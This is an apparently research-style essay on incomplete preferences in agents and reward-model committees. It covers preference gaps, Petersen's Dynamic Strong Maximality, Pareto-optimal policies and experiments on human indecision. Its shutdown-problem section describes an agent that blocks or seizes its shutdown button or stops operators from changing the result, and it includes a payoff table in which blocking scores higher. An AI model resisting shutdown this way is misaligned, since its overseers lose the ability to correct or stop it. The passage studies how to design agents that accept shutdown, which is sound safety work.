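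Wentworth describes the general pattern in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. An agent prefers A2 to A1 and has a preference gap between B and each of them. It commits in advance to accept some swaps from A1 to B and some from B to A2, with probabilities that leave the total chance of B unchanged. This moves probability from A1 to A2, which is an improvement by the agent's existing preferences.

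Once David and John waive their vetoes, the pair swaps mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, acting on a complete ranking with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. A single agent that maximized the average of their utilities would do the same, as would one that gave David anywhere between a third and two-thirds of the weight. With the vetoes in place, no complete ranking fits the pair's behaviour, because it would have to put mushroom at least as high as anchovy, anchovy at least as high as pepperoni, and pepperoni above mushroom.

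The contract works only if it is binding, because John loses a point by keeping his promise when the pair has mushroom and someone offers anchovy. John would also refuse the contract if both already knew they were starting with mushroom, because David would then have no veto worth trading.

### Thornley's reply

Thornley replied that the waste comes from a short-sighted veto rule, as Wentworth acknowledges in the discussion below *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. The rule compares each offer only with the current option. An agent with preference gaps can compare whole plans instead.

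The pizza example allows four plans, if we assume that the pair always swaps mushroom for pepperoni:

| Plan | David's average | John's average | Complete ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both vetoes | 2.25 | 1.75 | None |
| Waive John's veto only | 2.75 | 1.5 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Waive David's veto only | 2 | 2.25 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| Waive both | 2.5 | 2 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |

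An agent that applies the unanimity rule to plans will reject the first plan, because waiving both vetoes is better for both David and John. It has a preference gap between any two of the other three plans, so it can follow any of them. It therefore avoids waste without needing a contract between its parts.

But each of the three remaining plans fits a complete ranking of the pizzas, and planning ahead rules out the only plan that doesn't. The agent's later choices between pizzas therefore show no gaps in its preferences, even though its preferences between plans have gaps.

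### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea of choosing between plans into an exact rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. It extends a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. At each decision, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the plans that are still available. A plan specifies a choice for every situation that could arise.
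2. It removes every plan that it ranks below another available plan.
3. It removes any plan that it ranks exactly equal to one it has already removed, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.
4. It removes any plan that is worse than one it could have followed from an earlier point.
5. It follows any plan that remains.

The third step matters only for agents whose preferences are not fully transitive. If A is better than B and B is exactly as good as C, a transitive agent also ranks A above C, so the second step has already removed C. Petersen's proofs assume only the weaker condition that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference.

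The fourth step prevents a loss that gaps would otherwise allow. Suppose the agent has pepperoni and can swap it for anchovy, then anchovy for mushroom. It has no preference about either swap. If it chose freely each time, it could trade away pepperoni and end up with mushroom, which is worse for both David and John. Under Petersen's rule, an agent that has taken the anchovy will refuse the mushroom, because it could have kept the pepperoni.

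Petersen proves that, even under uncertainty, an agent following this rule never carries out a plan that it ranks below another it could have followed. If the agent plans afresh at every decision, the proof requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent intends to do after it. The proof doesn't need this condition if the agent reasons backwards from its last possible choice. Preference gaps therefore don't force an agent to waste opportunities, so the argument for removing them rests on a false premise.

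It is harder to tell whether the rule removes the gaps anyway. Petersen calls it "trammelling" when a series of choices makes an agent act as though its preferences were complete. He argues that this doesn't happen to an agent that knows which choices may lie ahead, because it could carry through any plan it was free to choose at the start. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it still picked the direction arbitrarily.

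Unforeseen options, however, can leave the agent without a free choice. Suppose it gives up pepperoni for anchovy, and only then learns that it can have mushroom. It has to keep the anchovy, although it has no preference between anchovy and mushroom. Petersen proves a limit on this effect when options fall into classes such that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but none from different classes. However many offers arrive, the agent remains free to choose at least one option from each class. In the example, mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy forms another, so the agent can still choose freely between pepperoni and anchovy.

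This theorem doesn't cover every committee. Suppose the options are plain, pepperoni and mushroom pizzas, and the committee has one member for each topping. The committee can rank plain against either of the others but can't rank pepperoni against mushroom, so the pizzas don't divide into classes. Petersen also leaves aside cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events, and says the argument about foreseen choices is conceptual, not a formal proof.

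### Does planning complete the preferences at the start?

Wentworth objected, in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that the rule merely moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start. The agent picks one plan and from then on acts as though it had the complete preferences that fit that plan. Wentworth sees no reason why it should matter that nobody could have predicted those preferences.

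Petersen answers that the plans the agent is free to choose show what it lacks a preference about. If two plans are both acceptable, and stay so when one improves slightly, the agent has no reason to push the outcome towards either. The pizza plans pass this test. If both averages for the plan that waives both vetoes rise by 0.1, to 2.6 and 2.1, the plan that favours David, at 2.75 and 1.5, is still acceptable.

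Wentworth and Petersen are describing different moments. The agent has a real gap in its preferences before it picks a plan, but its behaviour doesn't show one afterwards. The later behaviour seems more important for the shutdown problem. Wentworth worries that an agent could choose arbitrarily between a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button and one in which nobody does, and then stop its operators from changing the result. Petersen agrees that a free choice at the start is not enough and that the agent needs further principles to make it accept shutdown.

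Thornley proposes such a principle in a long comment on *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. He accepts that an agent with gaps will act as though it had completed its preferences when that is the only way to avoid a loss. But completion only turns gaps into preferences. It does not reverse a preference that the agent already has. Thornley would therefore train the agent to prefer one action to another if it does at least as well whenever shutdown comes, and better for at least one possible time. In his example, the agent can leave the button alone or pay one unit to block it:

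| Action | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if shutdown comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) |
| Block the button | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |

Blocking has the higher expected total, 1.8 against 1.2, so an agent that maximized the total would block. Under Thornley's principle, the agent leaves the button alone because doing so is one unit better in each column. It might later come to prefer a late shutdown with a total of 2 to an early one with a total of 1. Thornley argues that this new preference would affect the choice about the button only if the agent had first treated some possible outcomes as impossible and later as possible, which a competent agent should not do.

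This reply assumes that an agent always gives something up by resisting. One commenter pointed out that an agent might be able to seize the button without giving anything up. Leaving the button alone would then not be better at any possible time of shutdown, so Thornley's principle would not require it, and a deal across the gap could become attractive again. The commenter also worried about a loss that comes only after the first possible shutdown. The principle still covers that case, because leaving the button alone does equally well if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late. Thornley described the argument as new and was not yet confident in it.

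Wentworth replies to these proposals that a different decision rule is not automatically enough. An observer can always model the agent as paying to switch exactly when it prefers the alternative, and infer its preferences from its behavior. Those inferred preferences must be incomplete, whatever rule the agent uses internally. Petersen claimed that Dynamic Strong Maximality achieves this, but Wentworth wanted to work through a case in which the agent could randomize its commitments, and they had not settled the question.

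### What could stop the members from trading?

Even members who would gain from a contract may fail to make one. The simplest obstacle is the burden of negotiating and enforcing it. David and John each gain 0.25 from waiving both vetoes, so if this burden reduced each member's payoff by 0.3, they would do better to keep their vetoes, and the gap would remain.

Private information is another obstacle. The contract depends on how much each member loses when he waives his veto, and each has a reason to exaggerate. John loses 1 when anchovy replaces mushroom, and David loses 1 when pepperoni replaces anchovy. If each claimed a loss of 2.5, John would demand that y be more than 1.25 times x, and David would demand that x be more than 1.25 times y. No pair of probabilities satisfies both demands, so they would miss a deal that benefits both. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*,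 describes a related problem for two parties who share an AI system. To win more influence over the system, either party might overstate how well it could do without an agreement.

The members may also disagree about how likely the offers are. Suppose David thinks each of the two vetoed offers has a 25% chance of arising, while John thinks the offer he would veto has a 40% chance and the offer David would veto has only a 10% chance. David will agree only if y is less than twice x, and John only if y is more than twice x, so again there is no deal. But disagreement can also make a deal easier. If John's two estimates were swapped, he would expect to gain 0.7 from waiving both vetoes, compared with 0.25 if he shared David's estimates.

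These obstacles are common between people and companies, but they would probably be weaker between parts of a single agent, which can share information and have no legal fees. Relying on them to preserve a gap would therefore be risky.

### Averages can trade on behalf of reward models

The members of a learned committee cannot make contracts, because a frozen reward model assigns scores and cannot promise anything or give up a veto. But the same trades can happen without negotiation if the training method applies the veto to average scores.

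Suppose two reward models evaluate a change to a policy's answers on two equally common prompts:

| Change | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New answer to prompt 1 | +3 | −1 |
| New answer to prompt 2 | −1 | +3 |
| Average over both prompts | +1 | +1 |

The committee will veto both changes if it judges each answer separately, but it will accept them together if it judges the whole policy by average scores, because each member gains a point on average. Member 2 in effect gives up its veto on the first prompt in return for member 1 giving up its veto on the second.

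Of the methods described earlier, PAMA and Multi-Objective SPIBB don't make such trades, because PAMA applies its vetoes to single answers and Multi-Objective SPIBB applies them to single states. MO-HCPI allows them because it tests only average performance. Gradient methods that follow each member's average score also allow them.

Two opposed changes can combine into a gain for both members if the gains are large enough relative to the losses. If one change is worth (+a, −b) and the other (−c, +d), some mixture of them benefits both members exactly when a × d is greater than b × c. In the table, these products are 9 and 1, so such a mixture exists. For changes of (+1, −2) and (−2, +1), they are 1 and 4, so no mixture benefits both.

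With many prompts, these trades force the policy towards a single exchange rate between the members. Suppose the policy accepts a change worth (+1.5, −1) on one prompt but refuses a change worth (+3, −1) on another equally common prompt. Reversing the first change and accepting the second would be worth (+1.5, 0) in total, which neither member would veto. A policy with no such improvements left must accept changes above some exchange rate and refuse those below it, as an agent with complete preferences does.

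A similar trade removes a preference gap that would otherwise pass the sweetening test. Let the two members score answer X at 3 and 1, and answer Y at 1 and 3. On one prompt the policy can give X or Y, and on another, equally common prompt it can give Y or a sweetened X+, with scores of 3.2 and 1.2. Three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Member 1's average | Member 2's average |
|---|---|---|
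| Always X on the first prompt, always Y on the second | 2 | 2 |
| Either answer half the time on both prompts | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Always Y on the first prompt, always X+ on the second | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The policy in the middle row behaves as though it had a gap, because it chooses between X and Y at random even after X is sweetened. A committee that compares policies by their averages will replace it with the policy in the last row, which always picks the sweetened X over Y. The unanimity rule therefore selects against the gap-like behaviour it seemed likely to produce.

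The pressure is weak in this example because the sweetening was small. Each member gains only 0.05, and noise in training could easily hide a difference of that size. The pressure is stronger where the policy treats similar trade-offs very differently on different prompts. A veto on each answer would protect the gap completely, but it would also block the change in the earlier example that would give each member a whole point. Developers who want lasting gaps have to accept some losses like this or limit these vetoes to the few choices where a gap matters.

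### Why a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum

These examples are instances of a general theorem. If a policy can mix other policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the members' average scores. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a short geometric proof, which for two members runs roughly as follows:

1. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its average scores, J₁ and J₂.
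2. A policy can make one random choice at the start, following policy π with probability p and policy π′ otherwise. Its point lies on the straight line between the points for π and π′. The set of achievable points is therefore convex, which means that it contains the whole line between any two of its points.
3. Take a Pareto-optimal policy with scores (a, b). No achievable point lies in the region where both scores are higher.
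4. This region is also convex. Two convex sets that do not overlap always have a straight line between them, and here the line passes through (a, b).
5. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region of better points. Its equation is therefore w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ = constant, where neither weight is negative.
6. Every achievable point lies on the line or on the side with lower weighted sums, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than the Pareto-optimal one.

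With more members, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent takes the place of the line.

If the agent can't mix policies by choosing between them at random, a Pareto-optimal policy may not maximize any weighted sum of the members' scores. Suppose only three policies exist, with scores of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). The third is Pareto optimal, but no weights select it. For any weights that sum to 1, its weighted sum is 1.5, and one of the other two has a weighted sum of at least 2. If the agent can toss a coin between the first two policies, it gets (2, 2) on average, and the third is no longer Pareto optimal. A language model already chooses its answers at random, so a large enough network can approximate a mixture of two policies. A small network may not be able to, and then some of its Pareto-optimal policies may not maximize any weighted sum. A KL penalty doesn't change the argument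 if every member's score includes it, because a mixture's penalty is never larger than the average penalty of the policies it mixes.

When a weight is zero, the reverse statement depends on the definition of Pareto optimal. If all the weight is on member 1, policies with scores of (5, 1) and (5, 3) tie, although the second is better for member 2 and no worse for member 1. Critch avoids the problem by calling a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for everyone. Under the stricter definition, which also requires that no other policy help some members and hurt none, the reverse holds if every weight is positive.

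Pareto optimality doesn't determine the weights. As Critch points out, a policy that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal. But the baseline narrows the range. In the pizza example, a committee that starts with both vetoes in place has averages of 2.25 for David and 1.75 for John. It would reject waiving only John's veto, because his average would fall to 1.5, and waiving only David's, because his would fall to 2. Of the three undominated plans in the table, only the contract improves on the baseline for both.

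Even with the theorem, the committee still has a preference gap. When it compares two Pareto-optimal policies with different scores, at least one member vetoes the switch in each direction, and a small improvement to one policy will often leave both vetoes in place. But this gap between policies doesn't give the trained policy a gap between options. Once training has reached a Pareto-optimal policy, an agent with complete preferences could have made all the same choices. If two answers to a prompt have the same weighted sum, the policy may choose either, but this is a tie at those weights rather than a preference gap.

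A gap could remain in the policy's own choices in three ways, though none of them makes it dependable. Imperfect training may stop before it has found every available trade. Training may also never cover some situations, and Pareto optimality doesn't constrain what the policy does in a situation with zero probability, because its behaviour there doesn't affect its average score. Finally, a gap could appear between one round of training and the next, because developers who change the options and train again may get a policy with different weights.

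### Weights that shift as predictions are tested

The theorem applies to averages that the members calculate before the policy acts. If the members have different beliefs, the weights set at the start can change later. Critch and Russell show this with a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

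If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If they instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own estimate. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum cannot carry out the bet. It gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two-thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one-third, and splits it if her weight is in between. The colour makes no difference. To be Pareto optimal, the robot has to multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that this person gave to what it has since observed:

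current weight ∝ starting weight × probability of the observations, given the robot's actions

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then has a weighted value of 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. The bet isn't worth making if they disagree less. If each were only 60% sure, a red cake would raise Alice's weight only to 0.6, and the robot would split the cake.

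The proof treats the two people as two possible worlds. In one, Alice's beliefs are true and only her utility counts, and in the other the same holds for Bob. A Pareto-optimal robot acts as though it did not know which world it was in, so it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. When the two people have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed because the observations favour neither person. This special case is an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Desai, Critch and Russell named the general approach negotiable reinforcement learning and built a simple agent to study how it settles such bets in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018).

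Like the pizza contract, the arrangement requires the members to give up their right to veto later. If Bob could object after seeing a red cake, he would insist on half, and they would be back to 20 each. A committee that applies the unanimity rule again at every step therefore cannot make the bet.

The effect of new evidence on a learned committee depends on what its members disagree about. Rival estimates of a single reward make competing predictions, because each implies a probability that people will prefer one answer to another. Suppose one member scores X a point above Y and another scores it a point below. The first gives X a 73% chance of being preferred, and the second gives it 27%. If an annotator then picks X, the rule above multiplies the first member's weight relative to the second's by about 2.7. After ten such results in a row, the ratio would be about 22,000 to 1, and the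 committee would have become a single reward model with complete preferences. A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model don't make competing predictions about the same event, so no observation would shift weight from one to the other.

Shifting weights can also make complete preferences look incomplete. Someone who watched the robot divide many cakes without noticing their colour would see it sometimes favour Alice and sometimes Bob, and making Bob's cake slightly larger would not change the pattern. But the robot has a complete ranking at any one moment. The observer could discover this only by repeating the choice with a cake of the same colour.

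## How can a preference gap be told from attachment to the status quo?

An agent that refuses to swap one option for another may have no ranking of the two, may prefer the one it has, or may prefer the new one but not by enough to make switching worthwhile. The refusal looks the same in each case, so an observer has to vary the offer and see when the agent accepts.

### Four tests on three agents

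Suppose three agents each hold the answer s from the earlier example, which the three members score at 4, 6 and 8. Someone offers them Q, which scores 3, 12 and 12, and all three refuse:

- A unanimity committee refuses because its first member would lose a point.
- A minimum maximizer refuses because the lowest score is 3 for Q and 4 for s.
- A mean maximizer with a switching cost of 4 refuses because Q raises the average by only 3, from 6 to 9.

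Only the mean maximizer has status-quo attachment, since it ranks Q above s and keeps s anyway. Four further offers help to tell the agents apart:

| Offer | Unanimity committee | Minimum maximizer | Mean maximizer with switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. s, when the agent holds Q | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| 2. Sweetened Q (3.5, 12.5, 12.5), when it holds s | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
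| 3. Improved s (4.1, 6.1, 8.1), when it holds s | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| 4. A choice of s or Q, when it holds neither | Undecided | Takes s | Takes Q |

Swapping the option that the agent holds distinguishes the minimum maximizer from the committee, because the minimum maximizer prefers s to Q and will move to s whenever it can. The mean maximizer, like the committee, refuses to move in either direction. It scores s three points below Q, and switching would subtract another four.

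Sweetening Q, the usual test for a gap, doesn't distinguish the three agents, because all of them still refuse to switch. The committee's first member still loses half a point, the lowest score is still below 4, and the average gain of 3.5 is still smaller than the penalty for switching. A larger sweetening wouldn't help either, because all three agents switch at about the same point, when every member's score for Q rises by one. Sweetening can distinguish the committee's gap from a tie, but neither of the other two agents has a tie.

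The test needs supporting assumptions. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions of rationality under which such arguments reveal incomplete preferences. The mean maximizer violates the assumption that an agent's refusals express its ranking of the options.

The third test offers an answer that every member scores slightly higher than the current one, which exposes the switching penalty. The tester doesn't need to know how large the penalty is, because a fixed penalty must be at least 3 to explain why a mean maximizer refuses Q, and a penalty that large also blocks any smaller improvement in the average.

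However, some agents may dislike large changes more than small ones. The improved s might be the same answer with a spelling mistake corrected, while Q is a completely different answer. Such an agent would then accept the improved s and refuse Q, just as the committee does. To rule this out, the improved s should differ from s about as much as Q does.

The fourth test removes the current option, so the agent has nothing to be attached to. The minimum maximizer takes s every time and the mean maximizer takes Q. The committee must also choose, but the unanimity rule doesn't determine which option it takes. It might choose at random or take whichever answer is listed first, so the tester should vary the order. The tester should also repeat the choice with Q sweetened, because a choice that stays mixed after sweetening isn't a tie.

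This last test is hard to run on an agent that is already working, because continuing its task is then the status quo. The tester has to offer the choice before the agent starts either task.

Gambles provide a variation on the third test. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, consider someone with a preference gap between A and B who is choosing between two tickets. The first pays A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. The second pays an improved B on heads and an improved A on tails. They argue that a rational person must prefer the second ticket, because it offers an improved version of each prize at the same odds. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the person has no preference between the two tickets' prizes.

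With s and Q as the prizes and an improvement of half a point, the members' average scores rise from 3.5, 9 and 10 to 4, 9.5 and 10.5. A committee that compares averages will trade the first ticket for the second, but a mean maximizer with a switching cost of 4 won't. A committee that checks each outcome separately will also refuse, because the first member loses on heads and the other two lose on tails. Accepting the trade is therefore evidence against a large switching cost, but a refusal could come from either a switching cost or checking each outcome separately.

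### How a KL penalty differs from a switching cost

A KL penalty can also keep a policy where it is, but it affects the policy's choices differently. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy chooses between any two answers with these odds:

new odds = reference odds × exp(reward difference/β)

Suppose the reference policy chooses between two answers equally often, β is 1, and one answer earns 0.1 more reward. The odds of choosing that answer become exp(0.1), or about 1.105 to 1, so the trained policy chooses it about 52.5% of the time. An agent with a fixed penalty of 4 for switching would ignore a difference of 0.1 but always switch if the difference exceeded 4.

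The KL penalty is in principle easy to distinguish from a preference gap, because under the penalty even a small improvement to an answer changes its odds. When β is 1, raising an answer's reward by half a point multiplies its odds by 1.65, whatever they were before. If a policy has a preference gap, the odds should change only when the improvement is large enough to overcome the objections.

The effect can be too small to detect. A tester needs about 3,100 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 52.5% from 50% at the 5% significance level. If β is 10, the same difference in reward produces a rate of only 50.25%, and the tester needs more than 300,000 choices. A heavily penalized policy could therefore be mistaken for one with a preference gap if the tester tried only small improvements. A larger improvement is more informative, since sweetening by five points would raise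 the rate to 62% even when β is 10.

The penalty can also mislead someone who uses the fourth test. Suppose the reference policy gives s 99 times as often as Q, and developers train it under the mean rule with β = 1. Q's three-point lead multiplies its odds by about 20, but the trained policy still gives Q only 17% of the time. It would seem to prefer s, although Q has the higher mean reward. Developers can correct for this by dividing the trained policy's odds of giving Q by the reference policy's odds, which recovers the factor of 20 and therefore the three-point lead. The correction assumes that training has run long enough to reach the best policy under the penalty.

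A switching cost favors whatever the agent has at the time, while the KL penalty favors behavior close to the reference policy's. The two overlap if the reference policy tends to keep what it has. A language model could learn this tendency from human writing, and a strong penalty would preserve it, so developers should run the same tests on the reference policy. The penalty applies only during training, so any tendency to avoid changing course that remains afterwards is part of the trained policy's own behavior.

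### Inertia as a separate assumption

Economists usually distinguish lacking a preference between two options from how a person then chooses. The economist Truman Bewley modelled someone who has one utility function but is unsure how likely events are, and so uses a range of probabilities. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) explain in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, this person ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the range. The probabilities therefore play the same role as the experts in Gilboa and colleagues' model. For example, two of Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles depend on whether a dictionary's word of the day is a verb. One pays $11 if it is and $9 if it isn't, and the other pays $2 if it is and $14 if it isn't. Someone who values each dollar equally and puts the chance of a verb between 30% and 40%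 can't rank them, because the first gamble is worth less on average at 30% ($9.60 against $10.40) but more at 40% ($9.80 against $9.20).

This rule doesn't determine which gamble the person will take. Bewley added a second assumption, inertia, under which people keep their current option unless they strictly prefer another. Someone who already has one of the two gambles therefore keeps it, whichever it is. A person with the same preferences but no inertia could toss a coin instead.

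The pizza committee has both a preference gap and inertia, so an agent can lack a ranking between two options and still resist giving up the one it has. Wentworth treats the gap and the inertia as one by reading a missing preference as a preference for staying put. In the first three tests, someone with Bewley's inertia would behave just like the unanimity committee, so passing them doesn't show that an agent would give up its current option without resistance.

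Other economists modeled the attachment directly. Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005) develops a theory of choice that allows for such a bias and includes the standard theory as a special case. In their later *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), a person maximizes a utility function over a set of options limited by what they start with.

An agent of this kind could be very hard to tell from a unanimity committee. Suppose it maximizes the average score but considers only options that no member scores below the agent's current one. Like the committee, it refuses to swap s for Q or Q for s, refuses the sweetened Q, and accepts the improved s. But when it holds neither answer, nothing limits its choice, and it takes Q every time. Only this last of the four tests shows that the agent has a complete ranking, which it follows only when its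 current option allows.

The remaining possibility is that an agent without a current option chooses either answer because the two are tied. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that choices can distinguish a tie from a preference gap. Standard theory assumes a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this condition, a person who finds both s and Q acceptable when choosing between them should accept both or neither from any larger menu that includes both. An indifferent person satisfies the condition because the two options are interchangeable to them.

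A committee does not. If the menu also includes P, with scores of 5, 7 and 8, the committee rejects s, because P is better for two members and no worse for the third. It still accepts Q, because the second and third members prefer Q to P. Eliaz and Ok build a theory of choice on a weaker condition that allows this pattern. A tester can look for this pattern without giving the agent a current option, but must find every option the agent would accept, either by asking or by repeating the choice many times.

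### What experiments on people have found

People often stay with what they have, and there seems to be more than one cause. In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, Sautua had participants choose between two gambles, one of which was the status quo. He varied the conditions across groups to compare two explanations for inertia. One was regret aversion, the fear of regretting a switch that turns out badly, and the other was indecision caused by unknown probabilities. Inertia was large, and the two causes mattered equally. Even in people, then, a refusal to switch is poor evidence of a preference gap.

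Some experimenters therefore gave people a way to avoid choosing other than keeping what they had. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants postpone a choice. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan 2005) describes the design. Each choice was between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Participants came to two sessions, and in the first they could either commit to an option or wait. Committing immediately earned a small bonus, so someone who was merely indifferent would commit.

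Some participants gave up the bonus and waited. Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences were significantly incomplete, and Danan reports that indecision was about the same for riskier and safer lotteries. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that people postpone a choice exactly when they can't rank the options. Someone with a complete ranking might also wait, for example because they expected their circumstances to change before the second session.

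Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues used a similar method with headsets instead of lotteries. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% of participants in the headset study paid a small amount to defer a choice to the end of the experiment, and people chose more consistently when they could defer than when they had to choose.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used a coin toss instead of a delay. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns:

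1. Urn A held 100 red and black balls in known proportions. Over 21 questions, the chance of winning fell from 100% to zero in steps of five percentage points.
2. Urn B also held 100 red and black balls, but nobody in the room knew how many there were of each.
3. In every question, participants could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked for them.

Someone who treats urn B as equivalent to one particular chance of winning should be indifferent between the urns at most once. If urn B seems as good as a 40% chance, they should prefer urn A when it offers 45% and urn B when urn A offers 35%. Someone with a range of estimates for urn B may instead use the random device throughout that range. Cettolin and Riedl note that the device was neither a default nor the status quo, so inertia can't explain why people used it.

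Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of their 55 participants from the main analysis for making clearly inferior choices in the first or last question, such as taking urn A when it had no winning balls. Among the other 35, 23% never used the device, 29% used it once and 48% used it at least twice. Most of those who used it repeatedly did so in consecutive questions, as we would expect if they held a range of estimates.

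Two further experiments tested this interpretation. One replaced urn B with a guaranteed €7.50, and 90% of participants used the device at most once. Repeated use therefore seems to depend on the unknown probabilities rather than on carelessness about small differences. The other raised the prize for urn B by a third, to €20. About 60% of participants still used the device at least twice, and they tended to do so when urn A had a higher chance of winning.

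A person might put the chance of winning with urn B between 33% and 47%. If the prizes are equal, they may use the device when urn A offers a 35%, 40% or 45% chance. If urn B's prize is larger and they value each euro equally, they may use it when urn A offers from 45% to 60%. At 45%, they can't rank the urns before or after urn B's prize is raised, which is the sign of a preference gap. But the experiment used different people for each prize, so it could not show that any individual passed this test.

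Repeated use of the device does rule out the minimum rule. Suppose urn A guarantees a 40% chance. The random device guarantees only 36.5%, halfway between 40% and 33%, so someone who judges each option by its worst case would choose urn A.

Some other people with complete preferences might like to randomize. Cettolin and Riedl's revised version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), added an experiment to distinguish a liking for randomizing from a preference gap. Among people who showed the same pattern as in the first experiment, about half behaved as though they had incomplete preferences and about a third as though they liked randomizing. The rest fitted both descriptions. If those shares carry over to the first experiment, about a quarter of its participants showed a pattern that points specifically to preference gaps.

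Nielsen and Rigotti asked people more directly, giving 639 participants 50 comparisons between gambles on the word of the day. Each comparison had four possible answers: prefer the first, prefer the second, rank them exactly the same, or don't know. An algorithm learned from the answers and picked a gamble for the participant in a separate question. It ignored any comparison marked "don't know", which gave people a reason to use that answer when they were unsure.

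39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. They also seemed to understand how this answer differed from a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". People reported ties mostly between similar gambles and gaps between very different ones. This supports the earlier warning about distance, because someone who dislikes large changes would produce a similar pattern.

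Participants also made the same comparisons with only the first two answers available, either before or after the four-answer version. Those who stated a strict preference in the four-answer version chose the other gamble in the two-answer version 14% of the time. These reversals were most common in the comparisons that other people had marked "don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two sets of questions. If every reversal counts as a hidden gap, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. But a person with a complete ranking who sometimes makes mistakes would also reverse some choices, as Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge. An AI system that answers the same question differently on different occasions may likewise have incomplete preferences or be making mistakes.

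### Would more data close the gap?

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes, which parallels the distinction between rival estimates and separate objectives. Nielsen and Rigotti illustrate the difference with a person who can't choose between two insurance policies. Better information could settle the choice if the person doesn't know how likely they are to fall ill, but it won't if they don't know how much risk they are willing to take.

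Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether the gaps came from tastes or from uncertainty about probabilities. In the original experiment, 47% of participants were unsure how likely the word of the day was to be a verb. Of these, 43% reported at least one gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Nielsen and Rigotti then repeated the experiment with about 300 new participants and told them the exact probability. Only 11% were now unsure of it, but 37% still reported a gap, almost the same as before. Most of the gaps in these simple gambles therefore seem to have come from tastes.

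Developers could run a similar test on a committee of reward models by giving its members more comparisons. Suppose two members each rank answers X and Y by which one won more of the comparisons they saw. In one committee, both members estimate the same reward, and annotators prefer X 60% of the time. In the other, one member learns from people judging helpfulness, who prefer X 60% of the time, and the second learns from people judging harmlessness, who prefer Y 60% of the time. If each member sees its own set of comparisons, the chances that the two members disagree are as follows:

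| Comparisons per member | Two estimates of one reward | Two objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26% | 74% |
| 100 | 4% | 96% |
| 400 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

More data brings the rival estimates together, while the separate objectives disagree more reliably because each member becomes surer of its own ranking.

If annotators are evenly split, two estimates of the same reward will favour different answers about half the time, however many comparisons they are fitted to, so counting disagreements is not enough. But the estimated leads will shrink with more data. On the scale that reward models use, a typical lead would be about 0.2 points after 100 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000, so even a mild sweetening would eventually make both estimates favour the sweetened answer. In the committee with two objectives, each lead settles at about 0.4 points and the gap stays the same width. Developers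 should therefore measure how much sweetening closes a gap and whether that amount falls as data accumulate.

The result could still be misleading. Extra comparisons on ordinary answers may do little to settle disagreements about unusual ones, so a gap between estimates could persist because the new data didn't cover the unusual answers. Two reward models with different designs can also end up with different rankings from the same data if one is too simple to fit it. And if ensemble members do come to agree, they may all be making the same error.

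Whether a disagreement between rival estimates is a preference gap depends partly on the definition. Such a disagreement passes the sweetening test and counts as a case of incomplete preferences in Bewley's model. Nielsen and Rigotti describe a more general rule that requires agreement under every probability and every utility function, without distinguishing disagreement about probabilities from disagreement about utilities.

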